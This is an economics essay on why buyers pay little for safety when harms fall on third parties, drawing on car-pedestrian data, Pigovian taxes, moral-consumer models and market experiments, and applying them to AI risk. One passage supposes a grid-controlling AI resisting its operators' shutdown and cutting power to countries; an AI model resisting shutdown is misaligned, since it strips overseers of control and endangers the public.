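# Why buyers pay little for safety when harms fall on third parties

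## Who bears the harm from a product

A safety rating is a published score or label that compares products by how much harm they may cause. Car buyers have had such ratings for decades, and people now discuss them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Part of the hope is that customers who can see which product is less dangerous will pay more for it, so careful companies will earn back what they spend on safety. This works only if the customers are the people in danger, or care enough about the people who are.

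### Brakes and car fronts

Bad brakes endanger the driver, but a tall, blunt front end does the driver little harm and is much more dangerous to pedestrians than a low one. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined 202 crashes in which vehicles struck people aged 16 or older. At 27 miles per hour, the average speed in those crashes, a typical car had a 30% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, while a typical pickup, whose front stands 13 inches higher, had a 62% chance. The sample was too small to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, an analysis of single-vehicle crashes, did find a significant difference. Tall front ends were associated with a risk of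 death about 44% to 45% higher than low, sloped ones.

The price of a pickup covers the steel, the engine and the seats, but not the broken leg of a stranger it hits. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on people outside it and is missing from the price. Those people, who neither bought nor sold the product, are called third parties, or outsiders. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about industrial smoke in 1920 but never used the word "externality", as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. In *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, the legal scholar Gregory Shill applies the idea to car design, comparing the danger of large vehicles to pollution and treating pedestrians as third parties.

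Buyers may still take harm to strangers into account. People internalize a harm when they count it in their own decisions, and they do so because they would suffer it themselves, because somebody will make them pay for it, or because they mind hurting others. A driver who expects a lawsuit after a crash has internalized part of the danger to pedestrians, and so has a driver who would feel terrible about injuring one.

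Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a product or one of its features. Suppose that better brakes save the driver $500 worth of injury on average over the life of the car, and that a lower, softer front end saves pedestrians the same amount. A driver who knows both facts and thinks only of personal safety would pay up to $500 for the brakes and nothing for the front end, even though the two improvements do equal good. Real drivers are not that selfish. Some might pay $20 for the front end, and a few might pay the full $500, but how much people actually pay to protect strangers is an empirical question.

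Most real products can harm both their users and outsiders. In a paper written at the AI company OpenAI, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake part whose failure could have hurt the people in the car, pedestrians and other drivers. Buyers who pay for good brakes to protect themselves also protect these outsiders. But with the fronts of cars, buyers' self-interest works against outsiders. Buyers like the comforts of a large vehicle and manufacturers earn higher margins on it, as Shill notes. Some features that protect the people inside may even endanger the people outside. So a market can give outsiders a good deal of safety that nobody meant to buy for them, which makes it easy to overestimate how much buyers care.

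### When the buyer is one of the victims

Drivers breathe exhaust fumes too, so they bear some of the harm from their own cars. Suppose a cleaner engine would prevent $1,000 worth of illness, spread evenly over a city of a million people. The driver's share of that benefit is a tenth of a cent. In general, if a purchase does harm worth *H*, spread evenly over *N* people including the buyer, a self-interested buyer has a reason to pay only *H*/*N* to avoid it, which is negligible when *N* is large.

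Shared harm reaches everyone, including the buyer, and one buyer's choice barely changes it. It is easy to confuse with harm to the buyer, since the buyer can get hurt in both cases, but paying for a safer product does little to protect the buyer from shared harm. Better brakes make the driver who buys them safer, while a driver who buys a cleaner engine still breathes almost exactly the same air, because the other cars still pollute. Shared harm therefore affects buying decisions in much the same way as harm to outsiders. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, so the buyer has to care about them to pay for it. A person can dread smog and support a law against it, yet still sensibly refuse to pay extra for a cleaner engine.

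AI systems can harm their buyers or third parties. In cases of misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. For example, a customer might get a model to write software that locks a hospital out of its patient records. The hospital suffers, while the AI company's other customers may notice nothing. Faivre and Cen argue that the costs of cyberattacks in general fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that the companies that release the models do not fully price them in.

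Catastrophic misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, with harm on the scale of a society or the world. A system that controls a continent's power grids might, for example, resist its operators' attempts to switch it off and cut power to whole countries. This is a shared harm because it would hit the company's customers along with everyone else, but the size of the disaster does little to change how much a buyer would pay for safety. Suppose that choosing the riskier of two AI subscriptions raised the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a trillion, and that the subscriber valued survival at $10 million. The subscriber's own expected loss would be a thousandth of a cent. For eight billion people who put the same value on their lives, the loss would add up to $80,000. The probability and the dollar value are made up, but the total loss would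 be eight billion times the subscriber's own whatever they were.

Askell and colleagues remark in a footnote that companies will not treat a very widespread harm as an externality if it also affects them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight. Customers' fear of a disaster affects a company's revenue only if it changes what they buy, and a customer who cannot change the risk has little selfish reason to buy differently. The exception is a customer large enough to affect the risk, such as a government that buys for a whole country or a client whose contract keeps a developer in business. Such a customer may have a selfish reason to pay for safety, because it would bear part of the harm itself.

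### What a rating can tell a buyer

One reason a buyer might not pay for safety is ignorance. Airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, and Askell and colleagues expect customers to have the same trouble with complex machine-learning systems. People who cannot tell how risky a product is cannot adjust how much they are willing to pay for it. A rating is a good remedy because it shows shoppers a property that only engineers can measure.

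Buyers also have less reason to act on a safety rating when the danger falls on someone else. Learning that a car has poor brakes gives a driver a personal reason to avoid it, but a deadly front end mainly endangers strangers. Shill observes that carmakers do not disclose the danger their vehicles pose to pedestrians, but doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, because individual buyers "lack appropriate incentives to internalize the social costs of the vehicles they buy."

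Information still matters when the harm falls on outsiders. Even a generous buyer cannot favor the car that is safer for pedestrians without knowing which car that is. Weak sales of a safer product therefore prove little about buyers' motives if nobody told them it was safer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has rated cars since 1978. According to its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), the ratings are meant to help people choose a car and to encourage safety improvements, and they have historically focused on the people inside. Between 2001 and 2021, annual US deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388. The rise in pedestrian deaths has many causes, and for most of those years American buyers had no official pedestrian rating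 to consult, so these figures don't prove that buyers pay for their own safety and ignore other people's.

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, crash-tests cars and publishes the results for shoppers. In the 2000s, it gave each model one star rating for protecting adult occupants and another for protecting pedestrians. In a statement carried by The Auto Channel, *New Rating System To Address Low Pedestrian Scores* (2008), Euro NCAP said that of 34 models tested in a year, 97% earned four or five stars for occupants, but none earned four for pedestrians and two-thirds got only two. It worried that many manufacturers were pursuing high occupant scores to attract customers while neglecting other areas. The European Commission, on its road-safety website, also called the industry's response on pedestrian protection very poor and expected it to improve only with new legislation.

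This would be expected if a rating affects the market mainly where buyers themselves are in danger. But it is evidence about manufacturers, who were guessing what customers wanted, and one score may have been harder to raise than the other. Euro NCAP itself said it believed buyers were interested in the safety of other road users.

People often state ethical preferences that they don't follow when they shop, which researchers call the attitude-behavior gap. The reference chapter *Attitude-Behavior Gap* mentions a popular shorthand for it, "30:3", meaning that 30% of consumers intend to buy ethical goods and 3% do. The causes it lists include habit, cost, lack of access, and the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good.

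In 2009, Euro NCAP began combining occupant and pedestrian protection, with other items, into a single overall score, so buyers no longer had to consider pedestrians separately. Euro NCAP (2009) gave the low pedestrian results as a strong reason for the change. A family that looks for five stars to protect itself now also rewards, without meaning to, a manufacturer that has softened the hood.

Cars did become safer for pedestrians. The average pedestrian score in Australia and New Zealand's rating program rose from 7.5 to 25 between 2001 and 2017, according to Paine, Paine and colleagues (2019) in *Trends in pedestrian protection for vehicles rated by Australasian NCAP*. McQuistion and Flanders (2025) reviewed the literature for the US regulator in *Review of Literature Addressing Vehicle Pedestrian Safety Market Trends* and concluded that pedestrian tests in consumer ratings appear to have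 influenced the design of European cars. They collected 112 press releases on pedestrian safety features from the six best-selling brands in Europe and found 33 statements promoting a good Euro NCAP score or another award. None of the releases credited regulation.

That last detail is weak evidence, since a company would rather advertise its commitment to safety than its obedience to the law. McQuistion and Flanders note that from October 2005 the European Union required new types of passenger car to pass tests with dummy heads and legs, and that researchers have found it difficult to say how much of any fall in pedestrian deaths the rules explain. The ratings very probably helped, but we cannot conclude that anyone paid extra to protect a stranger, because the law also pushed carmakers to protect pedestrians and, after 2009, the star rating reflected the buyer's own safety as well.

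### The claim and what would refute it

The claim to be tested is that a safety rating gives buyers a reason to pay more only if they bear the danger or care enough about those who do, and that most buyers do care about others, but not enough to pay a careful company much more. Even if the claim is true, ratings can still help third parties, because regulators, insurers and courts can use them too.

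Evidence that buyers pay large premiums, over time, for safety that protects only others would count against the claim that they pay little for it. The premium must be large relative to the harm avoided. If a feature spares strangers $500 worth of injury, a $5 premium comes closer to supporting the claim than refuting it. The premium must also last, because customers may react to a scandal for a few weeks without changing what companies find worthwhile to build. And the safety must protect only others, or nearly so, because otherwise buyers may have been paying to protect themselves. Survey answers and improvements required by law do not meet this standard.

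Two American car ratings show how a label's design affects whether prices can reveal what buyers will pay for other people's safety. To win a 2026 Top Safety Pick award, a vehicle must do well in tests of occupant protection and score at least "acceptable" at avoiding collisions with pedestrians (IIHS, 2026). If award winners sell for more, the higher price won't show which kind of protection buyers wanted. The US government labels pedestrian protection separately. It published its first results in September 2026, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met the standard. A yellow box on each vehicle's ratings page covers only protection for pedestrians' heads and legs, and shows whether the vehicle passed, failed, awaits a result or has no submission from its maker. If cars that pass keep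 selling for clearly more than otherwise similar cars that fail, that would count against the claim that buyers pay little for the safety of third parties.

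## What economic models predict about paying for other people's safety

Economic models can roughly estimate how much more people would pay for a product that is less dangerous to others. The estimates vary enormously because they depend on how much weight buyers give to harm suffered by other people. The simplest models assume that buyers give it no weight.

### Customers and strangers

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that companies often have good reason to protect their customers even without the threat of lawsuits. They give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and spares the user $100 worth of accidents. Customers who know this will pay $25 more for a saw with a guard, so the manufacturer will fit one. If customers knew everything about the risks, manufacturers would take every precaution that was worth more to customers than it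 cost.

Sales can collapse when a product visibly hurts the people who use it. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. It recovered to 24% after the manufacturer switched to tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol. Audi's US sales fell by 69% in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later blamed the drivers. So customers respond to perceived danger, whether or not it is real. Safety can also raise prices. Volvo has charged a premium, which Polinsky and Shavell attribute to its crash-test results and safety features.

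Economic models predict that the market will respond much more weakly when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear, easy to conceal or hard to trace to the product. They also predict more pressure on popular products than on obscure ones, because journalists and regulators watch popular products more closely. A rating could strengthen the market's response to some of the less visible harms, as long as those harms fall on customers.

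Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the market gives companies no reason to protect strangers. A pizza parlor loses business if its pizzas poison people, but they think it would be unlikely to lose any if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. They therefore see a stronger case for making companies pay compensation when the victims are not customers.

The only sales figures they offer for this come from the oil company Exxon, whose tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused a huge spill in Alaska in 1989. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. But revenue also depends on the price of oil, so these figures don't show how many drivers switched to other stations. The conclusion about strangers rests mainly on the assumption that customers ignore injuries to other people, though at least a few would surely switch pizza parlors if they had seen the accident.

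### When the customers are companies

Many customers of AI companies are businesses that build a model into their own services. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider of a large language model sells access to several competing businesses. These might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give travelers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking.

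The travel agencies bear the cost of these accidents, through damage to their reputations or penalties from regulators. The provider bears none of it directly, but it still has a reason to make its model safer, because the agencies will pay higher fees for a model that causes them less trouble. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell.

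An agency's cost per unit of output in the model is

*a* + *b*/*x*^*β*,

where *x* is the effective amount of safety training data and *β* measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The cost of accidents that more data could prevent is captured by *b*, while *a* covers the costs that would remain even with a perfectly trained model. The formula borrows from research on how the errors of AI models shrink as their training data grows.

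The provider may invest too little because it pays for all of its safety training but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $3 million of training would save five agencies $1 million each. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each one negotiates its own fee. If the provider captures half of each agency's savings, it will earn only $2.5 million from the training, so it won't do it. These figures are made up but follow the logic of Tsoy's bargaining model.

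Competition between the agencies, however, encourages them to invest in safety, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. As a result, agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. The provider's training helps every agency at once, so a provider with many customers may do enough that the agencies don't need to add any. Whether the provider underinvests therefore depends on how many customers it has and how well it bargains.

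Harm to outsiders affects these decisions only if it costs the agencies money. If a scammer used an agency's chatbot to defraud a stranger and nobody traced the fraud to the agency, the agency would lose nothing and have no reason to pay the provider for a model that refuses to help scammers. Even harm to the agencies' own customers counts only to the extent that it leads to fines or lost reputation. In an appendix, Tsoy includes the rest of that harm when calculating what would be best for society. Including it does not always justify more investment, because safer models make the service cheaper to provide, so people use it more and have more accidents.

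Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data and that cost a particular business money.

### Buyers with a conscience

Most people mind hurting others, and *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) models what such people would buy. In the model, *n* people each decide whether to buy one unit of a good. Each unit is worth *v* to its buyer, costs *p*, and causes environmental damage of *z*, which everyone shares equally. As with the cleaner engine, a selfish buyer counts only their own share of the damage, *z*/*n*, and buys if *v* − *p* is greater than *z*/*n*.

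A moral buyer instead follows a weaker version of Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they would want everyone to follow. The buyer imagines that each of the other people adopts the same buying rule with probability *κ* (kappa), which Fosgerau and Weibull call the degree of morality. It runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for someone who follows Kant's principle completely. This thought experiment represents the buyer's conscience, and the buyer doesn't expect anyone to copy the decision.

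The buying rule follows from adding up what the buyer would gain and lose in this imagined world. Buying the unit brings a gain of *v* − *p*, and the damage it does costs the buyer *z*/*n*. On average, *κ*(*n* − 1) other people would follow the same rule, and each of their purchases would cost the buyer another *z*/*n*. The total loss is

[1/*n* + *κ*(*n* − 1)/*n*] × *z*,

which is almost exactly *κz* when *n* is large. If there is no tax on the good, the person therefore buys it only if

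*v* − *p* > *κz*.

For example, a passenger who values a $300 flight at $330 gains $30 by flying. If the flight does $200 worth of damage to the climate, a passenger with a *κ* of 0.1 counts $20 of the damage and flies, while one with a *κ* of 0.2 counts $40 and stays at home. Passengers who don't know the damage, *z*, use their best estimate of it, so a label can change their decision by changing that estimate.

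Fosgerau and Weibull take a realistic value of *κ* from laboratory research, in which the average was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.8. At that average, a person would count $13 of every $100 of damage. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) found some Kantian concern in every type of participant. But the participants were playing games in which each player's choices affected the others, and people may behave differently in a shop, where they never meet the people they affect.

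### What a rating is worth to the buyer

Fosgerau and Weibull model whether people buy a good, but their rule extends easily to a choice between two competing products. Suppose two AI services are equally useful, and a rating shows that a year's subscription causes $200 of expected harm for the first and $50 for the second. A buyer who counts a share *w* of the harm would pay at most *w* × ($200 − $50) more for the safer service.

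| Who bears the harm | Share the buyer counts (*w*) | Most the buyer would pay extra |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | 1 | $150 |
| Outsiders, and the buyer has a *κ* of 0.13 | 0.13 | $19.50 |
| Outsiders, and the buyer has a *κ* of 0.1 | 0.1 | $15 |
| A million people including the buyer, who is selfish | 0.000001 | $0.00015 |
| Outsiders, and the buyer is selfish | 0 | $0 |

So a buyer who bears the harm values the same rating ten times as much as a buyer who does not bear it and has a *κ* of 0.1.

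Now suppose the safer service costs $40 a year more to run. Society would still benefit, since the service prevents $150 worth of harm. If the harm fell on subscribers, the company could charge them more than the extra $40. If it fell on outsiders, only subscribers with a *κ* of at least 0.27, about one standard deviation above the laboratory average, would pay the $40. The company might survive on this minority, but most customers would choose its cheaper rival.

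Applying *κ* to outsiders stretches Fosgerau and Weibull's model. Their buyers are among the victims and care about the damage because they imagine what they would suffer if others acted as they do. Fosgerau and Weibull point out that this reasoning excludes harm the buyer never experiences. A subscriber in Ohio loses nothing when criminals use the same AI service to rob people in Portugal, and would still lose nothing if everyone in Ohio subscribed. Taken strictly, the model predicts that this subscriber will pay nothing extra for safety, unless the thought of the robberies upsets them. The $15 in the table requires a looser reading of *κ*, as the share of other people's harm that a buyer counts for any reason, including sympathy and guilt. This share may differ from the one measured in the laboratory.

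In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, ratings can also increase total damage, though only in extreme cases. When people believe that every product of some kind is extremely harmful, moral buyers avoid nearly all of them. Ratings that identify the less harmful products bring these buyers back, but those products still do a lot of damage. In an example where a few people value the good highly and most value it little, ratings reduce total damage as long as no product's damage exceeds 2/*κ* times the good's average value to people. With a *κ* of 0.13, that limit is about 15 times the average value, so few ordinary products would come close.

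### Why a tax can make the label unnecessary

A Pigovian tax is a tax on each unit of a product, equal to the harm that unit does to others. In the example of the two AI services, it would add $200 to the price of the first and $50 to that of the second. The safer service would become $150 cheaper relative to its rival, so even a selfish subscriber would choose between them as if they bore the harm themselves.

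Fosgerau and Weibull find that a moral buyer would then behave exactly like a selfish one, if the government returns the revenue to the public in equal shares and the buyer knows it. In the buyer's thought experiment, each purchase of the more harmful service would do $200 worth of harm to the public but also give the public $200. These cancel out, so the buyer has no moral reason to avoid the service. The condition for buying changes from *v* − *p* > *κz* to *v* − *p* > *κ*(*z* − *t*), where *t* is the tax. When *t* equals *z*, the right-hand side is zero. A label would not change what these buyers do, because the price already reflects any information about the harm that the label could provide.

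Buyers who don't know about the refund count part of the harm twice. They pay the $200 tax and, with a *κ* of 0.1, also value the service at $20 less because of the harm. If no buyers knew about the refund, the best tax would be lower, at (1 − *κ*)*z*, or $180 for one service and $45 for the other. The tax on the safer service would then be $135 lower, and buyers' concern for others would add $15 to its advantage, matching the full $150 difference in harm. Such buyers are probably common. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in Canada and Switzerland in which many residents did not know they were receiving carbon tax rebates.

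The result also depends on the victims getting the refund, as they do in the model, where the public both suffers the damage and receives the money. If subscribers in Ohio got the refund for harm done in Portugal, the tax would still push them toward the safer service, but they might reasonably feel that they hadn't made up for the harm.

### Shopping and voting

In 2018, Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, although most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens. The vote-buy gap is the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) uses a simple model to show how this gap can arise even if people want the same thing when they shop and when they vote.

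Everyone in the model buys a dozen eggs. A dozen from caged hens costs *p*₁ and a dozen from cage-free hens costs more, *p*₂. The number of other people who buy caged eggs is *N*₁. Each person dislikes the caging of hens by an amount *λ* (lambda), measured in dollars per dozen caged eggs sold to anyone. Some people don't care, so their *λ* is zero.

A shopper who buys caged eggs pays *p*₁ and suffers *λ*(*N*₁ + 1) worth of distress, from everyone else's caged eggs and from one more dozen. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays *p*₂ and suffers *λN*₁. The distress over other people's eggs is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison, and the shopper buys cage-free eggs if

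*λ* ≥ *p*₂ − *p*₁.

A ban changes what everyone buys. The person who now buys caged eggs would have to pay *p*₂ − *p*₁ more, but would be rid of all the distress, *λ*(1 + *N*₁). That person supports the ban if

*λ* ≥ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(1 + *N*₁).

For example, suppose cage-free eggs cost $1.50 more per dozen in a town of 100,000 people. Forty percent of residents don't care about hens, and the rest have values of *λ* spread evenly between $0 and $2. Only residents with a *λ* of at least $1.50 buy cage-free eggs. They are a quarter of those who care, or 15% of the town, and the other 85,000 residents buy caged eggs. But a resident needs a *λ* of only $1.50/85,000, or about 0.002 cents, to support a ban on caged eggs. Almost everyone who cares will vote for the ban, so it gets 60% of the vote and the vote-buy gap is 45 percentage points.

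Vukina and colleagues derive a general formula for the gap. If a share *r* of people don't care and the highest value of *λ* is *h*, the gap in a large market is approximately

(1 − *r*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*h*.

The gap between how people vote and what they buy widens as the price difference grows, because fewer shoppers buy cage-free eggs while votes barely change. The gap is narrower when a larger share of people don't care.

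A single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, and so equally unlikely to make eggs more expensive. This small chance reduces the vote's expected cost and expected benefit in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which side the voter should prefer. A shopper, however, pays the extra $1.50 for certain and changes only one dozen eggs.

Vukina and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found no support for explanations like this model but some support for others, such as that shoppers mistake ordinary eggs for cage-free ones.

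The model also fits badly with Fosgerau and Weibull's. Shoppers in the egg model are selfish in that they consider only the effect of their own purchase. If each of them had a *κ* of 0.1, they would also consider what would happen if a tenth of the town followed their example. That would mean about 10,000 fewer dozen caged eggs, so anyone with a *λ* above 0.015 cents would buy cage-free. Nearly 60% of the town would do so, and the vote-buy gap that the model is meant to explain would almost disappear, even though a *κ* of 0.1 is below the laboratory average.

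The problem may be the assumption that concern rises in proportion to the total harm. Under the formula, a resident with a *λ* of $1 would be willing to pay about $85,000 to get caged eggs banned from the town, which is hard to believe. Explaining the vote requires only that people value a ban at more than the $1.50 it costs them.

Some shoppers may pay extra for cage-free eggs mainly because it feels good to do the right thing. Economists call this feeling a warm glow, and Fosgerau and Weibull note that it comes from the act itself rather than its consequences. People who buy for the warm glow might pay the same $1.50 whether their purchase helped one hen or a thousand, so that amount would be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent a much greater harm.

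### The price of a lower chance of disaster

The contrast between what one buyer can achieve and what all buyers can achieve together is sharpest for catastrophic AI risk. Consider an invented case in which a billion people use AI from a developer whose systems have a 1% chance of killing everyone. If all of them switched to a safer developer, the chance would fall to 0.5%. Assume for simplicity that each switch reduces the risk by the same amount, and that each user values survival at $10 million, which is roughly how US policymakers value a life, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*

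One switch would lower the risk by half a percentage point divided by a billion, or 5 in a trillion. This is worth $0.00005 to the person who switches and the same to each other user, so one switch is worth $50,000 to all billion users together. If everyone switched, each user would receive a benefit worth $50,000.

A selfish user would therefore not pay even a cent to switch, but would vote for a law that made everyone switch. If the safer developer charged $100 more, the law would cost the user $100 and bring them a benefit worth $50,000. The logic is the same as in the egg vote, except that the stakes are much larger and the user doesn't need to care about anyone else.

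Even a weak conscience should change how the user buys. A user with a *κ* of 0.1 would count a tenth of the $50,000 and pay up to $5,000 to switch, or about $42 a month for ten years. At the laboratory average of 0.13, the figure is $6,500. A user with a *κ* of only 0.001 would still pay $50. The objection that *κ* shouldn't extend to outsiders doesn't apply here, because the users are among the victims. The calculation also leaves out the billions of people who don't use AI.

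Some of the assumptions probably inflate these figures. Many of the world's AI users are far too poor to pay $5,000 for anything optional, and $10 million is an American value of life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates that, at that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. At a value of life of $1 million, a user with a *κ* of 0.1 would still pay up to $500. The straight-line assumption may matter less than it seems to. Perhaps a developer would ignore the first hundred million departures and then change course, but a user who doesn't know the threshold still has some chance of being the one whose departure triggers the change.

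Ordinary subscribers do not pay AI companies thousands of dollars extra for a lower chance of disaster. One reason is that no company sells a subscription with a trustworthy estimate of how much it would reduce the risk. But if users cared as much as the model implies, a developer that could show even a small reduction should be able to charge a lot for it. Users might still refuse to pay for several reasons.

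Users may not believe in the danger, or may doubt that switching would reduce it. A user with a *κ* of 0.1 who saw only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the risk figures were right would pay $5 instead of $5,000. If doubt is why users pay little, a more credible rating could raise what they pay by changing their beliefs.

Alternatively, users may believe the figures but not add up the benefits. The $5,000 is the sum of tiny benefits to a billion people, and hardly anyone makes that calculation when buying something. Someone who pays for the warm glow of choosing a responsible company might pay $5 a month whether it protected a thousand strangers or a billion. Better estimates of the risk would then make little difference to the price.

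The remaining possibility is that *κ* is far lower in the market than in the laboratory. If a user accepts all the other assumptions but would pay no more than $20 in total to switch, their *κ* must be 0.0004 or less, more than 300 times smaller than the laboratory average. That user would pay at most four cents to spare a stranger a guaranteed loss of $100. This prediction is easy to test because nobody has to believe in an AI disaster or think about a billion people at once.

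## Experiments in which buyers can pay to spare others

Buyers in a laboratory market in Zurich gave up roughly $9 for every $100 of loss they spared a stranger. An AI subscriber with a *κ* of 0.0004, as in the last example, would have given up four cents. This experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim that buyers pay little for the safety of third parties, because the buyers spent real money and got nothing for it except the knowledge that somebody else was better off.

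### A market with bystanders

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) put 112 people, mostly students, into seven markets, each with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who made no decisions. Everyone started each round with 100 points. A seller could offer either of two products, at any price, and both were worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful product cost nothing to make, but each sale took 60 points from a bystander. The harmless one cost 10 points to make.

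The buyers entered one at a time, saw the remaining products and their prices, and bought one or nothing. They did this 24 times, and one randomly drawn round determined everyone's earnings. Ten points were worth 2.50 Swiss francs, or about $2.50, so a harmful purchase in that round cost a bystander 60 points, or about $15.

Harmless products made up 44% of purchases. If everyone were selfish, sellers would have offered only the harmful product and competition would have pushed its price down to zero. The harmless share started at 50% and then stayed between 42% and 46%, so it did not disappear as people gained experience. Buyers paid 2.7 points more for the harmless product in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six. Sellers covered the rest of its extra cost.

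Buyers differed a great deal. In the second half of the experiment, 29% chose the harmless product every time they had a choice, and 23% never did.

To estimate how much buyers cared, Bartling and Weber assumed that a buyer's satisfaction with a purchase is

*u* = *βx* + *γy*,

where *x* is the buyer's own payoff, *y* is the bystander's, and *β* and *γ* (beta and gamma) are the weights the buyer gives them. They then looked for the weights that best fit the choices people made. Dividing *γ* by *β* gives the share of the bystander's loss that a typical buyer counts, which is the *w* of the earlier example with two AI services. In the basic market *β* was 11.3 times as large as *γ*, so *w* was about 0.09.

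| Version of the experiment | Harmless choices | Points a buyer would give up to spare a bystander 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic market | 44% | 9 |
| Eight sellers instead of six | 54% | 10 |
| Buyers must click to see which products are harmful | 40% | 9 |
| Buyers must pay 1 point to see which products are harmful | 40% | 4 |
| The same choices outside a market | 54% | 12 |

The last row comes from 35 other people, who faced the same choices as the buyers but saw them as ways of dividing points among three people, with no mention of products or prices. Their *w* of 0.12 is close to the average *κ* of 0.13 from laboratory games. The buyers in the market cared only somewhat less.

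Bartling and Weber contrast this with an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which trading made people much less willing to protect a third party, a mouse. Every trade in that market killed a mouse, so participants could spare the animal only by not trading. Buyers in Zurich could instead pay a few points more for a product that spared the third party. A safety rating similarly lets people choose a less harmful product rather than go without.

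Adding sellers lowered prices but did not make people behave less responsibly. The share of purchases that were harmless rose from 44% to 54%, though the increase was not statistically significant. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who pay lower prices may be more willing to spend some of their savings on others.

Stronger competition could still hurt a careful seller. In the basic market, sellers covered about half of the harmless product's extra cost out of their own profits. If competition eliminated those profits, they would have to charge the full 10 points extra. A buyer who counts 9% of a bystander's 60-point loss would pay only about 5 points extra to prevent it. Only buyers who count at least a sixth of the loss would pay the full 10. Zurich evidently had some such buyers, but a company that had to recover all its safety spending from customers would have to rely on them.

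When buyers had to click a button to find out which products were harmful, they did so 73% of the time. When finding out cost 1 point, or 25 cents, they did so only 42% of the time, and those who didn't pay usually bought a harmful product. The *w* of 0.04 in that market therefore reflects chosen ignorance as well as indifference. A free, prominent rating would remove that ignorance and, judging by the other rows of the table, might double what people will pay to protect a stranger.

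### Another country, more victims and richer buyers

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013) compared Switzerland with China in *Do markets erode social responsibility?*, an expanded version of the paper. Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for bystanders outside markets, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. People who are equally kind when dividing money can evidently behave differently when they shop, perhaps because they have different ideas about what a shopper owes to strangers. This makes it risky to predict purchases from a *κ* measured in games, and the 44% from Zurich may be unusually high.

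Harms spread thinly over many people might be easier to ignore. In *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019) repeated the experiment and compared harm to a single bystander with harm to many. They again found a good deal of responsible trading, and spreading the harm changed the results only slightly. FORRT's catalog of replications lists the repeat as successful in its entry *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*. Buyers therefore seem to respond to the total loss, not only to the harm to each person. But the "many" victims in a laboratory are still a small group, so the result may not hold for a loss shared by eight billion people.

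In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber also tested whether people buy more responsibly as they get richer. Sellers could choose among 11 products, and each extra point they spent on production reduced the loss to each of six bystanders by one point. After ten rounds, some buyers' incomes rose. Moderate increases had very little effect. Only very large ones, comparable to the growth of China's income per person between 2006 and 2017, clearly led people to choose less harmful products. Sellers responded by raising their markups on those products, so they kept part of the extra money buyers paid as profit.

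Bartling and colleagues report a less encouraging result from an experiment by the economist Friedrichsen. Consumers could buy from a firm that charged more but paid its worker a higher wage. They chose that firm only 13.8% of the time, and rich consumers chose it less often than poor ones. But the experiment had fewer than 40 consumers, and workers earned slightly more than firms on average, so a buyer who wanted to help the worse-off had little reason to pay extra.

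### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Protecting a stranger in Zurich meant giving up a few points, but protecting others sometimes puts the buyer in danger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about a self-driving car that must either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. They ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 people each and paid each participant 25 cents.

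In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. In a third survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. The program that would sacrifice the passenger received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

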